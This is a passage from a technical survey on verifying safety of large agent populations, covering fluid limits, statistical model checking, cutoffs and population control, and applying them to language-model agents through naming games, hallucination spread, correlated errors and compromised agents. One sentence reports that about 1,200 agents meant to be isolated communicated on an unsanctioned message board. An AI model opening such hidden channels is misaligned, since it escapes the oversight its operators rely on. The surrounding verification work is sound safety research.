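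An interval of width 1 on a logarithmic scale spans a factor of 2.7 in output. Budde and colleagues criticise the kind of stopping rule the study uses, and their survey lists the Chow–Robbins method as MultiVeStA's default. The study's large differences, such as a final log output of 22.7 with continued exploration against 10.4 without it, are probably real, but its nominal 95% intervals are less certain.

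*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a population of AI agents. It uses Schelling's segregation model, in which agents on a grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. One of the roughly 320 agents used a language model to judge which neighbours were similar to it, and the others followed the usual rule. In preliminary checks of four language models, the two smallest made wrong judgements or got stuck, while the two largest passed every check. The simulations used the smaller of the two that passed.

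MultiVeStA estimated the share of satisfied agents over 60 steps from 20 runs of each version, and the difference between versions was not significant. This is weak evidence that the language model had no effect, because the confidence intervals could be up to 10 percentage points wide, while one agent's own satisfaction changes the share by about 0.3 percentage points.

The 20 runs took about two seconds with the usual rule and 8,917 seconds with the language model, or about 7.3 seconds per call. At that speed, the 18,445 runs needed for an error of 0.01 would take 95 days on the same machine. If all 320 agents used the language model and the calls ran one after another, those runs would take about 83 years. Faster hardware and parallel calls would reduce these times greatly, but for such agents the time per decision matters far more than the number of states.

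### Costs compared with fluid methods

The number of runs does not depend on the population size N, but, as Bortolussi and colleagues note, the computing time for each run typically grows in proportion to N. In the worm model, each computer changes state about 1.5 times in the first 10 time units. A simulator that handles ten million events per second would therefore take the following times.

| Computers | Events per run | 18,445 runs (error 0.01) | 1.84 million runs (error 0.001) |
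|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 million | 46 minutes | 3 days |

Sampling is therefore practical even for a million agents if they are this simple, and many machines can share the runs. The fluid calculation takes a fraction of a second for either network, consistent with the several-hundred-fold speed-ups in the worm test described earlier.

For averages, the comparison is less one-sided, because a larger population also makes each run more informative. In a network of a million computers, the share infected by time 1.7 has a standard deviation of about 0.0009, so one run, which takes a fraction of a second, gives a good estimate of the risk for a single computer. A certified interval still takes many runs, because a single run does not show how much runs vary. For requirements on the whole population, a larger population does not make runs more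 informative in the same way, because each run still gives one yes or no.

More simulation runs reduce the sampling error as far as computing time allows, but solving the differential equation more accurately does not reduce the gap between the fluid limit and the finite population. Sampling also works when the conditions of Kurtz's theorem fail, for example on clustered networks or when agents have long memories, as long as the simulator includes these features. Neither method shows whether the simulator or the equation describes the deployed agents correctly.

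A verifier can use sampling to check the fluid limit at a population size small enough to simulate quickly. If 18,445 runs with 1,000 computers give an estimate within 0.01 of the fluid value, then with 95% confidence the fluid error at that size is at most 0.02. Repeating this for several population sizes N shows whether the error shrinks roughly like 1/N, but it is an assumption that the trend continues up to a million computers.

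Sampling also quickly reveals some of the fluid limit's errors described in earlier sections. In the simplified opinion model with 32 agents, a hundred runs would almost certainly include some wins for opinion B, which the fluid limit rules out. Both methods can miss rarer events. Under the fluid limit, the epidemic with 100 agents has no chance of dying out within 1,000 time units, and 10,000 runs would most likely show no extinction either.

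The fluid limit can in turn expose mistakes in a simulator. In a single run with a million computers, very close to 73.0% should be infected at time 4. A result of 70% would be far outside the random variation, so either the code or the equation must be wrong.

Because the fluid calculation takes little computing time, a verifier can also use it to search thousands of combinations of rates for those that come closest to violating a requirement, and then simulate those combinations. This works well when the fluid limit ranks the combinations correctly. It can miss combinations that violate the requirement only because of random fluctuations, so some of the simulation runs should test combinations that appear safe in the fluid limit.

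## What approximate guarantees and exact parameterized proofs each establish

Fluid limits and sampling both allow some exceptions, whereas an exact parameterized proof allows none. Writing the guarantees out in full shows where the exceptions lie. If agents have an unsafe state, an exact proof of safety establishes that

for every N, every run, every time t and every agent, the agent is not in the unsafe state at time t.

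Kurtz's theorem establishes that

for every horizon T, tolerance ε > 0 and risk δ > 0, there is a size N₀ such that, for every N ≥ N₀, the probability that the occupancy vector strays from the fluid limit by more than ε before time T is at most δ.

N₀ may depend on T, ε and δ, and finding a value for it takes a certified error bound.

| Guarantee | Population sizes | Runs | Time | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
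| Exact parameterized proof | All | All | Unlimited | All |
| Fluid limit | All from some unknown N₀ upwards | All but a share δ | Up to T | Fractions, to within ε |
| Certified error bound | All from a known N₀ upwards | All but a share δ | Up to T | Fractions, to within ε |
| Statistical model checking | The one simulated | An estimated share, with stated confidence | Usually up to a deadline | Any property that a program can check on a run |

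The exact proof usually relies only on which moves are possible, not on their rates, so it gives no information about waiting times or averages. For example, mutual exclusion, the requirement that at most one agent at a time uses a shared resource, holds even if no agent ever uses the resource.

A failed exact check can also be uninformative. The worm model violates the requirement that at every moment at least one computer is uninfected, because in some runs the worm reaches every computer before anyone patches one. One such run, however unlikely, is enough to refute the requirement. In the fluid limit, the infected fraction peaks at 75.6%, which is a much better guide to what will happen in a large network.

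A fluid limit can refute an exact requirement, such as that no agent is ever unsafe before time T, but cannot prove it. If the limiting fraction of unsafe agents reaches 1% before T, every large enough population almost certainly violates the requirement. If that fraction stays at zero, there may still be one unsafe agent, or fifty, however large the population is.

### Why no algorithm covers every case

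A model checker can in principle settle each population size N by exhaustive search, but it would never finish checking all of them. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can always decide, from a property and a description of a family of finite-state systems, one for each N, whether every system in the family has the property.

Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, sketches a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether some population of agents, all running the same small program, can reach a given state. Each agent simulates one cell on the tape of a Turing machine, storing the cell's symbol, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, the machine's control state. Neighbouring agents exchange messages to move the head. If the machine accepts its input, it uses only a finite number of cells, so a population of that size reaches the accepting state. If the machine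 never accepts, no population of any size reaches that state. An algorithm for all population sizes could therefore decide whether any Turing machine accepts its input, which is impossible.

The agents in this proof have to know who their left and right neighbours are. The problem is easier when agents have no such identities. Esparza reports that if agents communicate by broadcast, where a message reaches all the others at once, an algorithm can decide whether any agent in any population can reach an unsafe state. In the worst case, its running time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials of any fixed height. For agents that meet in pairs, Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues report in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* that safety is decidable, and so is liveness, which requires something to happen eventually.

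The population models in the earlier sections have interchangeable agents, so exact methods can often handle them too. The algorithm that Esparza describes searches backwards from the unsafe configurations. Suppose that N agents share one lock. An idle agent can start work only by taking a free lock, and it returns the lock when it stops. Mutual exclusion fails if two agents are at work together. Working backwards, the algorithm finds three conditions from which this can happen:

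- At least two agents are at work.
- At least one agent is at work, another is idle, and a lock is free.
- At least two agents are idle, and two locks are free.

Another step back adds no new conditions, so the search ends. The population starts with N idle agents and a single free lock, which meets none of the three conditions for any N, so mutual exclusion holds for every population size. With two free locks at the start, any population of two or more agents would meet the third condition, and two agents could work at once.

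The search always ends because every condition sets a minimum number of agents in each state, and a theorem guarantees that the algorithm cannot keep finding new conditions of this kind forever. The fluid limit cannot answer this question because it cannot distinguish one agent at work from two. Among a million agents, these are fractions of 0.000001 and 0.000002, and both tend to zero as N grows.

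### Cutoffs

In some systems, checking small populations is enough to decide whether a property holds for all population sizes. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) defines a cutoff as a number c such that the property holds for c agents if and only if it holds for every larger number of agents. A verifier then needs to check only size c and the sizes below it.

In a token ring, for example, agents pass a single token in one direction, and only the agent holding it may use the shared resource. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) shows that rings have a cutoff of 2k, where k is the number of agents that the property refers to at once. Mutual exclusion refers to two agents, so its cutoff is four. If each agent has ten states, a ring of four has at most 10,000 global states, whereas a ring of a million could have 10^1,000,000.

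Four agents are enough because the other agents in the ring affect the two in question only by holding the token for a while. In each direction around the ring, the two are either neighbours or have other agents between them, and rings of up to four agents cover every combination. The result applies to properties that do not count individual steps.

Other systems have cutoffs that depend on the size of the agent's program. Bloem and colleagues give one for agents that may move only if some other agent is in a certain state. This cutoff is the number of agent states plus two. For an agent with ten states, the verifier must check systems of up to 12 agents, and the 12-agent system alone has 293,930 possible combinations of counts.

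Such results may no longer hold after a small change to the model. Aminof and colleagues note that the problem becomes undecidable if the token in a one-way ring carries a single bit of information. They prove that it is also undecidable in two-way rings if agents can choose the directions in which they send and receive the token.

A cutoff can also be too large to use. According to *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020), every combination of system and safety property has a cutoff, but for broadcast protocols it can grow faster than any primitive recursive function of the size of the agent's program. The paper also gives a small example in which an agent can reach a certain state only if there are at least 16 agents. A verifier who tested every size up to 15 and assumed the pattern continued would wrongly conclude that no agent can reach that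 state.

All these proofs make strong assumptions about the agents. In the framework of Bloem and colleagues, the agents are copies of a fixed set of finite-state programs and are linked in a fixed pattern such as a ring. They coordinate instantly, without buffering messages. Namjoshi and Trefler (2016) warn that such restrictions can limit applications to real protocols. The alternative is to analyse each protocol individually.

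### One failure in a million agents

Suppose each agent independently has a one-in-a-million chance of committing an unsafe act during some period. In a population of a million, one agent fails on average, so the failing fraction is about 0.000001, which is negligible for most purposes. But the probability that at least one agent fails is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

| Agents | Average number of failures | Probability of at least one failure |
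|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected failing fraction is the same in every row. A distribution-level guarantee can therefore be almost certain to hold even when at least one agent is likely to fail. Among the million agents, for example, the probability that more than ten (0.001%) fail is about one in 100 million.

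If failures are independent, keeping the chance of any failure among a million agents below 1% requires a risk of about one in 100 million for each agent. If failures are correlated, and each agent has a one in a million risk, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from one in a million to 100%.

Fluid model checking is not accurate enough to certify such small risks. Under the conditions of Allmeier and Gast, its error for a single agent is at most C/N for some constant C. Added up over N agents, this error allows up to C failures on average. However large the population is, a few agents may therefore fail even if the fluid calculation gives each one a risk of zero.

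Sampling can address the question directly for a single population size. If 300 runs of the whole population produce no failures, the 3/n rule from the previous section limits the chance of any failure in a run to about 1%. The agents need not be independent, because each run counts as one observation.

### Matching the guarantee to the requirement

The right guarantee depends on how the harm grows with the number of failing agents. If each agent adds a little to the total, as with the load on a server, the spread of a worm or the average harm to users, a distribution-level guarantee is enough. An exact requirement would usually be too strict. For example, no server can reply quickly in every run, because in some runs all the clients send requests at once.

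Keeping the fraction of failing agents small is not enough for mutual exclusion, because two agents that write to the same file at once can corrupt it, however large the population is. The same is true when a single act could be catastrophic, such as deleting the only copy of a database. An exact proof is the natural goal for these requirements. Without one, the verifier needs a bound on the probability of any failure in the whole population.

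Many systems need both kinds of guarantee. If a million agents share a file through a token ring and each keeps the token for a millisecond, each agent gets a turn only about every 17 minutes. The proof of mutual exclusion holds for this ring but does not show the delay, which an operator would have to calculate from the average time agents hold the token.

### The objection that exact proofs concern only a model

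An exact proof applies only to a model of the system. It depends on assumptions such as instant coordination, and it cannot rule out failures that the model leaves out, such as an agent that crashes halfway through a message. A fluid result for the same system also depends on a model, and it adds an error from replacing the finite population with its limit.

Exact proofs also usually need less information from the model. The proof that a patched computer cannot become infected without first losing its immunity holds for any rates, while an error in an estimated rate changes the fluid curve for the worm's spread.

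On the other hand, an exact proof is more sensitive to a move the modeller has overlooked. Suppose the worm can also infect each patched computer directly, at a rate of one in a million per time unit. The fluid curve hardly changes, but the exact property is now false. In a network of a million computers, 85% of them patched, such infections happen about 0.85 times per time unit.

The objection is therefore most serious for requirements that need an exact proof. However, the assumption in question is a list of the moves one agent can make. An engineer can check this list against the agent's code without simulating a population, if the code is simple enough to examine.

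### Guarantees with probability one

Some useful properties cannot hold in every run. An agent may wait forever if the scheduler, which decides which agent moves next, never picks it. If the scheduler picks at random, such a run has probability zero. Probabilistic parameterized verification therefore still proves properties for every N, but with probability 1 ("almost surely") instead of in every run.

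Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2016), in *Reachability in Networks of Register Protocols under Stochastic Schedulers*, study agents that run the same finite-state program and communicate by reading and overwriting one shared register. A scheduler picks each move at random. They ask whether some agent almost surely reaches a target state, and prove that the answer stays the same from some population size upwards. This cutoff is at most doubly exponential in the size of the program, and an algorithm can determine the answer for populations beyond it with exponential memory.

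In one example, agents advance through stages numbered from 0 to n. An agent can move from stage i to stage i + 1 only after another agent at stage i has written i to the register and returned to stage 0. No agent can reach stage n unless there are at least n agents, in which case some agent reaches it with probability 1. If stage n were unsafe, tests with fewer than n agents would not reveal the problem.

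The theorem assumes that another agent can act between a read and a write. If an agent can do both without interruption, there may be no cutoff. Bouyer and colleagues give an example in which an agent reaches the target almost surely if the number of agents is odd, but not if it is even.

*Controlling a population* (Bertrand, Dewaskar and colleagues, 2018) studies the related problem of whether a controller can bring all the agents in a population of any size to a target state at the same time. The controller sends the same order to every agent, and an opponent decides how each agent responds within the allowed moves. The model was inspired by experiments with yeast, where researchers can change only the environment that all the cells share.

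A controller that can steer m agents can also steer any smaller number. So if it fails for some m, there is a largest population it can steer, and Bertrand and colleagues show that this size can be doubly exponential in the number of agent states. Their algorithm decides whether the controller succeeds for every m without searching for this limit. It takes exponential time, which is unavoidable in the worst case. When the controller can succeed for every m, the number of orders it needs is at most polynomial in m, but the degree grows with the number of agent states. For some ten-state agents, any strategy may need m⁴ orders, or 10^24 for a million agents.

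They also find that a controller can sometimes steer every finite population but not an infinite one. In one of their examples, the controller gives an order and the opponent splits the waiting agents into two groups however it likes. The controller then sends one group to the target, and the other returns to the start. By always choosing a non-empty group, the controller brings in at least one agent per round, so m agents take at most m rounds. With infinitely many agents, the opponent can put infinitely many in each group every time, so the controller never finishes.

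The fluid limit gives a similar wrong answer when agents respond at random. Suppose each agent picks its group by tossing a fair coin, and the controller always sends the first group. In the fluid limit, the waiting fraction halves in every round but never reaches zero, so the agents are never all at the target, whereas in every finite population they almost surely all get there. With a million agents, the chance that at least one is still waiting is 61% after 20 rounds and below 0.1% after 30.

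In *Controlling a random population*, Colcombet, Fijalkow and Ohlmann (2019) prove that an algorithm can decide whether a controller can almost surely steer randomly behaving agents to a target for every population size. They note that the corresponding question for infinitely many agents is undecidable. In one of their examples, the controller can almost surely steer seven agents to the target but not eight. An order splits the agents into two groups at random, and the controller sends the larger group to the target. The controller can do this three times, after which any agent left over is lost. With seven agents, at most three remain after the first round, one after the second and none after the third. Eight agents can split evenly every time, which leaves one agent over. If a fair coin decides each agent's group, this happens with a probability of about 5%.

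With 20 rounds instead of three, the same design works for up to 1,048,575 agents and loses its guarantee at 1,048,576. At that size, the controller fails only if all 20 splits are exactly even, which has a probability of about 2 × 10^−34. The exact answer changes from yes to no, but an operator would never notice the difference. Under a requirement of probability 1, this risk and the 5% risk for eight agents are both violations.

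*Optimally Controlling a Random Population* (Gimbert, Mascle and Totzke, 2024) shows that the random version of the problem also takes exponential time. For each agent state, the algorithm either limits the number of agents to a value no greater than the number of states or sets no limit, so it does not need exact counts for large groups. It starts with all combinations of such limits and orders, then removes those that can lead outside the remaining set or from which the target cannot be reached. It is not yet known how large the cutoff can be in the random version.

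Almost-sure success can take too long to be useful. In an example that appears in both papers on random agents, the controller repeats an order until exactly one agent is in an intermediate state, then sends that agent on to the target, because sending two at once could lose one of them. If each agent is in the intermediate state with probability one half after every order, isolating one of N agents takes 2^N/N orders on average, or about 50,000 for 20 agents and 10^28 for 100.

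## Whether populations of AI agents meet the assumptions

The theorems in the earlier sections apply to any population that meets their conditions, including one made up of AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. The case for relying on distribution-level guarantees for such a population has five premises:

- **Small state.** Each agent has few enough states for one equation per state.
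- **Known, fixed rates.** A verifier can measure the transition rates, and they do not change.
- **Weak, symmetric interaction.** No single agent has much influence on another, and only the number of agents in each state matters.
- **Independence.** Given the state of the population, the agents' random choices are independent.
- **Fractions.** The requirement concerns the share of agents in some condition.

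If all five premises hold, a fixed set of equations predicts what a large enough population will do. The premise about fractions, which the previous section covered, depends on what the operator wants and not on the agents, but the other four are questions of fact.

### Language models in a naming game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a population of language models that meets these four premises by design. The agents play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five games, and the prompt does not tell it that it belongs to a population.

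A remembered game has four possible outcomes, because the agent and its partner each used one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five games therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memory states.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one according to those probabilities. Flint and colleagues described each memory state to the model in a prompt and recorded the probabilities of the two words in a table, which serves as the agent's policy. A simulation can look up these probabilities instead of running the model at every step, which makes it practical to simulate many thousands of agents.

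The policy also determines the fluid limit. Suppose an agent would use word A with probability 0.9 and its partner would use A with probability 0.6. After their game, the agent remembers that both used A with probability 0.54, that only it did with probability 0.36, that only the partner did with probability 0.06, and that neither did with probability 0.04. Let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in memory state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The fraction x_k of agents in state k then follows

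dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i · x_j · P_k(i, j),

where one time unit is the time in which each agent plays one game on average. The first term describes agents whose memory changes, and the second those whose new memory is k. There are 1,365 such equations for a population of any size. A complete list of population states would have about 3 × 10^51 entries for just 24 agents.

### What the naming game shows

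Flint and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words, such as "short" and "tall". They began with 1,000 simulated runs of 24 agents each. Some populations amplified a preference that single agents had, some developed one where single agents had none, and some settled on the word that single agents disliked. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences, but populations of two models favoured "her" and populations of the other two favoured "his". So testing one agent before its first game does not show what a population of them will do.

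Larger populations were more predictable. With GPT-4o and one word pair, the share of runs that ended with the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. Above a threshold size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold was two agents for one combination of model and word pair and about 10,000 for another. For one pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more preferred the other.

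These thresholds come from simulation and are not certified bounds. If 1,000 runs all end the same way, the 3/n rule puts the chance of the other outcome at no more than about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

The equations explain why the favoured word wins. Near a population that agrees on one word, the largest eigenvalue of the linearised equations is the rate at which a small dissenting group grows, or shrinks if the eigenvalue is negative. For Llama agents choosing between "man" and "woman", the eigenvalue is 0.255 near agreement on "man", so a small group of dissenters doubles in the time each agent takes to play about 2.7 games. Near agreement on "woman", it is −0.252, so a small group of dissenters disappears.

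According to the eigenvalues that Flint and colleagues report, agreement on either word is stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, so the starting point determines which word the population settles on. All their populations start with empty memories, and the favoured word is the one they reach from that start. A guarantee for new agents therefore does not cover a population that has already been running, which could settle on the other word, for example after an operator merges it with a larger group that uses that word.

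Large Llama populations did not agree on which word to use for two of the word pairs. For "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable and the population keeps using both, as the equations also predicted.

The agreement between equations and simulations is expected, because the simulated population meets the conditions of the limit theorems by construction. The simulations are useful for showing the population size at which the two agree.

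Flint and colleagues also tested whether the policies represent the language models correctly. They had Phi-4 generate 1,000 answers in each of 64 memory states. The answer frequencies differed significantly from the policy in four states, and chance alone would produce about three. They also ran populations of real models for three combinations of model and word pair, with 50 runs per population size for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama. The results closely matched the simulations, although with so few runs the standard error can reach 7 percentage points for Phi-4 and 11 for Llama.

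This is good evidence that a fluid limit can describe language models that choose between two words. The evidence does not extend to agents that write free text, use tools, remember more than five games or choose their own partners.

### Agents with a larger state

The number of memory states grows quickly with the number of remembered games and the number of words. An agent that remembers ten games instead of five has 1.4 million states. If it remembers five games but there are ten words, it has about 10 billion, too many to query a model for each one.

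Agents that work on open-ended tasks have a very large number of possible states. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) gives typical sizes of about 100,000 tokens for a model's vocabulary and up to roughly a million tokens for its context, the text it can take into account at once. These sizes allow about 10^5,000,000 different contexts. An agent's state also includes more than its context. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) argues that comparisons of agents should cover the complete configuration, including instructions, memory, tools and the history of interactions.

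The best reply is that a verifier does not need each agent's full state. Epidemic models leave out almost everything about a person except whether they are infected, and a model of AI agents could likewise track only whether each agent's current answer is right.

Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, tested whether a differential equation could predict hallucination among 100 copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that answered questions together, each with its own documents. At every step, one agent received another's answer and answered again, and the researchers classed its new answer as truthful or hallucinated, meaning false and unsupported by its documents. They fitted the equation to the first 150 interactions and used it to predict the rest. Over ten runs, the predicted and actual paths had an average correlation of 0.93. A version that derives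 the transition probabilities from a simple formula for the agents' choices reached 0.90.

A high correlation shows that the curves have similar shapes, but they can still be far apart. Jain and colleagues also report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.044, which measures how far the predicted fractions are from the actual ones. If they used natural logarithms, this corresponds to an error of about 15 percentage points when the true fraction is one half. The equation is useful for forecasting, but a verifier could not rely on it to check a threshold of 60% when the prediction is 50%.

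Merging many contexts into one state can also make the rates change over time. Suppose that half of the agents with a wrong answer correct themselves at rate 1, and the other half, who have a misleading document, at rate 0.1. The average rate is 0.55 at first. A model with a single "wrong" state and this constant rate predicts that 6% are still wrong after five time units, but the true figure is 31%, because most of the agents who are still wrong have the misleading document. A rate fitted to early data does not capture this slowdown, and 150 interactions among 100 agents is still early, at only 1.5 per agent.

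Krishnamurthy and colleagues state the assumption behind such models, which they call a mean-field closure. It requires that, given an agent's current state and the fractions in the population, the distribution of contexts does not depend on time. They prove a limit theorem for the simplified model and note that its application to real networks depends on how accurate the closure is. A verifier can test the closure by checking whether agents that have been in a state for a long time leave it as often as recent arrivals. If they do not, splitting the state in two may help, though the model then needs more equations and more data.

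### How strongly agents influence one another

Kurtz's theorem requires that any one agent has little effect on any other, but it allows the population as a whole to have a large effect on each agent. In the naming game, for example, an agent's behaviour depends heavily on what others do, but each partner is one random draw from the population. The fluid limit is valid there, though it can have several stable outcomes.

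A single outcome also requires the population as a whole to have only a weak influence on each agent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove this for agents that are correct, uncertain or hallucinating. Their theorem assumes that every transition between the three states has probability at least ε, and that a change in the population fractions changes an agent's transition probabilities by at most L times as much, with both changes summed over the three states. If L is less than 3ε, each application of the transition rule multiplies the distance between any two populations by at most 1 − 3ε + L, so all populations approach the same equilibrium.

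The condition is strict. With ε = 0.05, L must be below 0.15, so changing the whole population from wrong to correct must change each transition probability by less than 15 percentage points. In the naming game, agents that have seen only one word use it almost every time, so the population's influence is close to 100 points. A model that fails the theorem's condition may still have only one equilibrium, but a verifier would have to prove that some other way.

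Jain and colleagues also showed experimentally how far a network can be from symmetric. They linked 100 copies of Llama 3.1 8B so that most agents had few outgoing links but some had up to 50. About a third of the agents received a correct document. More agents ended up truthful when the correct documents went to well-connected agents, so the number of agents with correct documents did not alone determine the outcome. Network size had no consistent effect. On two sets of questions, adding agents usually helped, but going from 100 to 500 agents did not. On questions about facts that had changed since the model's training, adding agents made the answers worse.

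Individual tests in these experiments can end far from the average. When agents exchanged only bare answers about news events, an average of 59% were truthful at the end, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 49 points. More than half of the tests must therefore have ended with at least 80% of the agents in agreement, either on the truth or on the same error. When agents could add explanations of up to 100 tokens, the average was 66% and the standard deviation was only 5 points.

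Allmeier and Gast proved that the mean-field approximation allows all agents to differ, as long as each pair interacts at a rate of order 1/n. An agent that instructs thousands of others breaks this condition, and so does a page they all read, because one message can then change a large part of the population at once. Such a channel may also exist without the verifier's knowledge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

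### Independent and shared failures

Copies of one language model share the same weights, often share the same instructions, and usually receive updates together. Their random draws are separate, but this makes their failures independent only if the failures come from those draws.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts. It might fail on any prompt with probability 1%, or it might always fail on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others. Testing single agents on random prompts gives the same failure rate in both cases. If 10,000 copies all receive the same prompt, about 100 fail in the first case, while in the second either all fail or none do.

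The table compares these two cases with a mixed one, in which half of the risk comes from an event that makes every agent fail.

| 10,000 agents, each with a 1% risk | Independent | Half of the risk shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 702 | 995 |
| Probability of more than 200 failures | 3 × 10^−19 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Probability of no failure at all | 2 × 10^−44 | 1 × 10^−22 | 99% |

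Sharing the whole risk makes a perfect record far more likely, which helps if a single failure would be a disaster. But it also makes a mass failure far more likely, which a cap on the failing fraction should prevent. The fluid limit predicts a failing fraction of 1% in every column.

Even a small correlation matters in a large population. If each agent fails with probability p and any two agents' failures have correlation ρ, the variance of the failing fraction is

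p(1 − p) · ( 1/N + ρ · (1 − 1/N) ).

The first term disappears as N grows, but the second approaches ρ · p(1 − p). With ρ = 0.01, a million agents vary as much as 100 independent ones. But in the worm network, the correlation is of order 1/N, so the fluctuations still shrink.

Randomness that all agents share is called common noise. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it keeps agents correlated even in an infinite population, so the limit stays random. Given the common noise, the agents in the limit are independent, so the law of large numbers still applies, and an average over N of them is typically within order 1/√N of its conditional mean.

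Suppose agents make an error at rate θ and correct it at rate 1. The fraction x of agents in error follows dx/dt = θ(1 − x) − x and settles at θ/(1 + θ). If an update leaves θ at 0.1, x settles at about 9%. If a flawed update raises θ to 1, x settles at 50%. With a 10% chance of a flawed update, the average over both cases is 13%, but any large population settles near either 9% or 50%.

A verifier can handle this by solving the equation once for each value of the common noise and weighting each result by that value's probability. If updates come at random times, the equation governing the population switches at those times, as with the shared gateway described earlier.

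The probability of a shared failure is much harder to estimate. A million agents that receive the same update give a million observations of individual randomness but only one of the update. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 updates without a mass failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the risk per update is at most about 1%. This assumes that past and future updates are comparable.

### Measured correlations between models

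An operator might try to avoid shared failures by using models from several companies. Researchers have tested this approach mainly by checking whether different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, models' errors will become less independent as the models improve.

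They also simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview. Every firm still interviewed a quarter of the applicants, so an average over firms would not have revealed the difference.

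Forecasting errors are also correlated across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. At an average correlation of 0.77, the mean of three equally accurate forecasts is as reliable as the mean of about 1.2 independent ones.

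Majority votes also become less accurate when models make the same errors. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

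Some of this agreement arises because any model is prone to certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou corrected for that in a study of 38 models and ten sets of questions. For every pair of models, they estimated how often the two would give the same wrong answer by chance, given each model's error rate and how strongly other models' errors converged on the same answers. Their score is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for maximum agreement.

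They also measured how different the models' writing was, using a program that compresses text. Two texts that share many patterns take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The excess agreement score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar, so choosing dissimilar models may roughly halve the excess agreement but does not eliminate it.

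A verifier can't use these figures as the correlation ρ for a deployed population, because they come from tests in which all models received the same questions, and most concern gaps in knowledge rather than unsafe actions. If a million agents work on unrelated tasks, a shared weakness affects only those whose tasks trigger it, and the fraction that fails can still be predictable. The danger is greatest when many agents receive the same input, such as a popular web page, the output of a faulty tool, or a message that agents pass on.

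### Learning, updates and attackers

The assumption of fixed rates may not hold when agents learn. Carmona and Laurière point out that when several agents learn at once, each faces an environment that changes as the others change. Rates measured at one time may therefore be wrong a few days later.

Whether learning agents meet the assumptions depends on how they learn. If an agent learns only by adding to its context or memory, its rates can stay fixed as long as that memory is part of its state, though this makes the state larger. In the naming game, for example, the agents change their choices with experience, but the table of 1,365 probabilities never changes. If learning changes the weights, an operator can train the model centrally and keep it fixed while the copies work. Carmona and Laurière study a similar approach, in which agents learn one policy centrally and then act separately.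 If the copies kept changing their own weights in different ways, the system would have neither fixed rates nor interchangeable agents.

After an update, a verifier has to measure the rates again and restart the equations from the current state of the population. The naming game needs only 1,365 new prompts for this, but for larger agents, measuring the rates may take longer than the time between updates.

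Some guarantees can still hold after updates if the rates stay within known limits. In the worm model, for example, raising the earlier bound on the infected fraction from 93% to 96% allows much larger changes. When 96% of the computers are infected, at most 4% are susceptible. Even if the internal infection rate κ_inf is 1.89 instead of 1, new infections occur at a rate of at most 0.04 × (0.1 + 1.89 × 0.96) = 0.0766 per computer in the network, while patching removes infections at a rate of 0.08 × 0.96 = 0.0768. The 96% bound therefore holds even if κ_inf changes at any time, as long as it never exceeds 1.89 and the other rates stay fixed.

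Attackers are harder to deal with, because they look for the cases where measured rates are wrong. A fluid limit can include them if they control a known share of the agents and behave in a known way. In the earlier opinion model with random teams of three, opinion A wins in a large population if it starts with more than half of the agents. Suppose now that a fraction z of the agents always support B. If a is the fraction supporting A, the drift is proportional to

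a · ( −2a² + (3 − z)·a − 1 ).

With z = 0.1, opinion A needs more than 56.5% of the population at the start to survive, and it then settles at 88.5%. Once z exceeds 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%, the expression in brackets is negative for every a, and A dies out whatever its initial share. An operator could use a calculation like this to decide how many compromised agents a population can tolerate.

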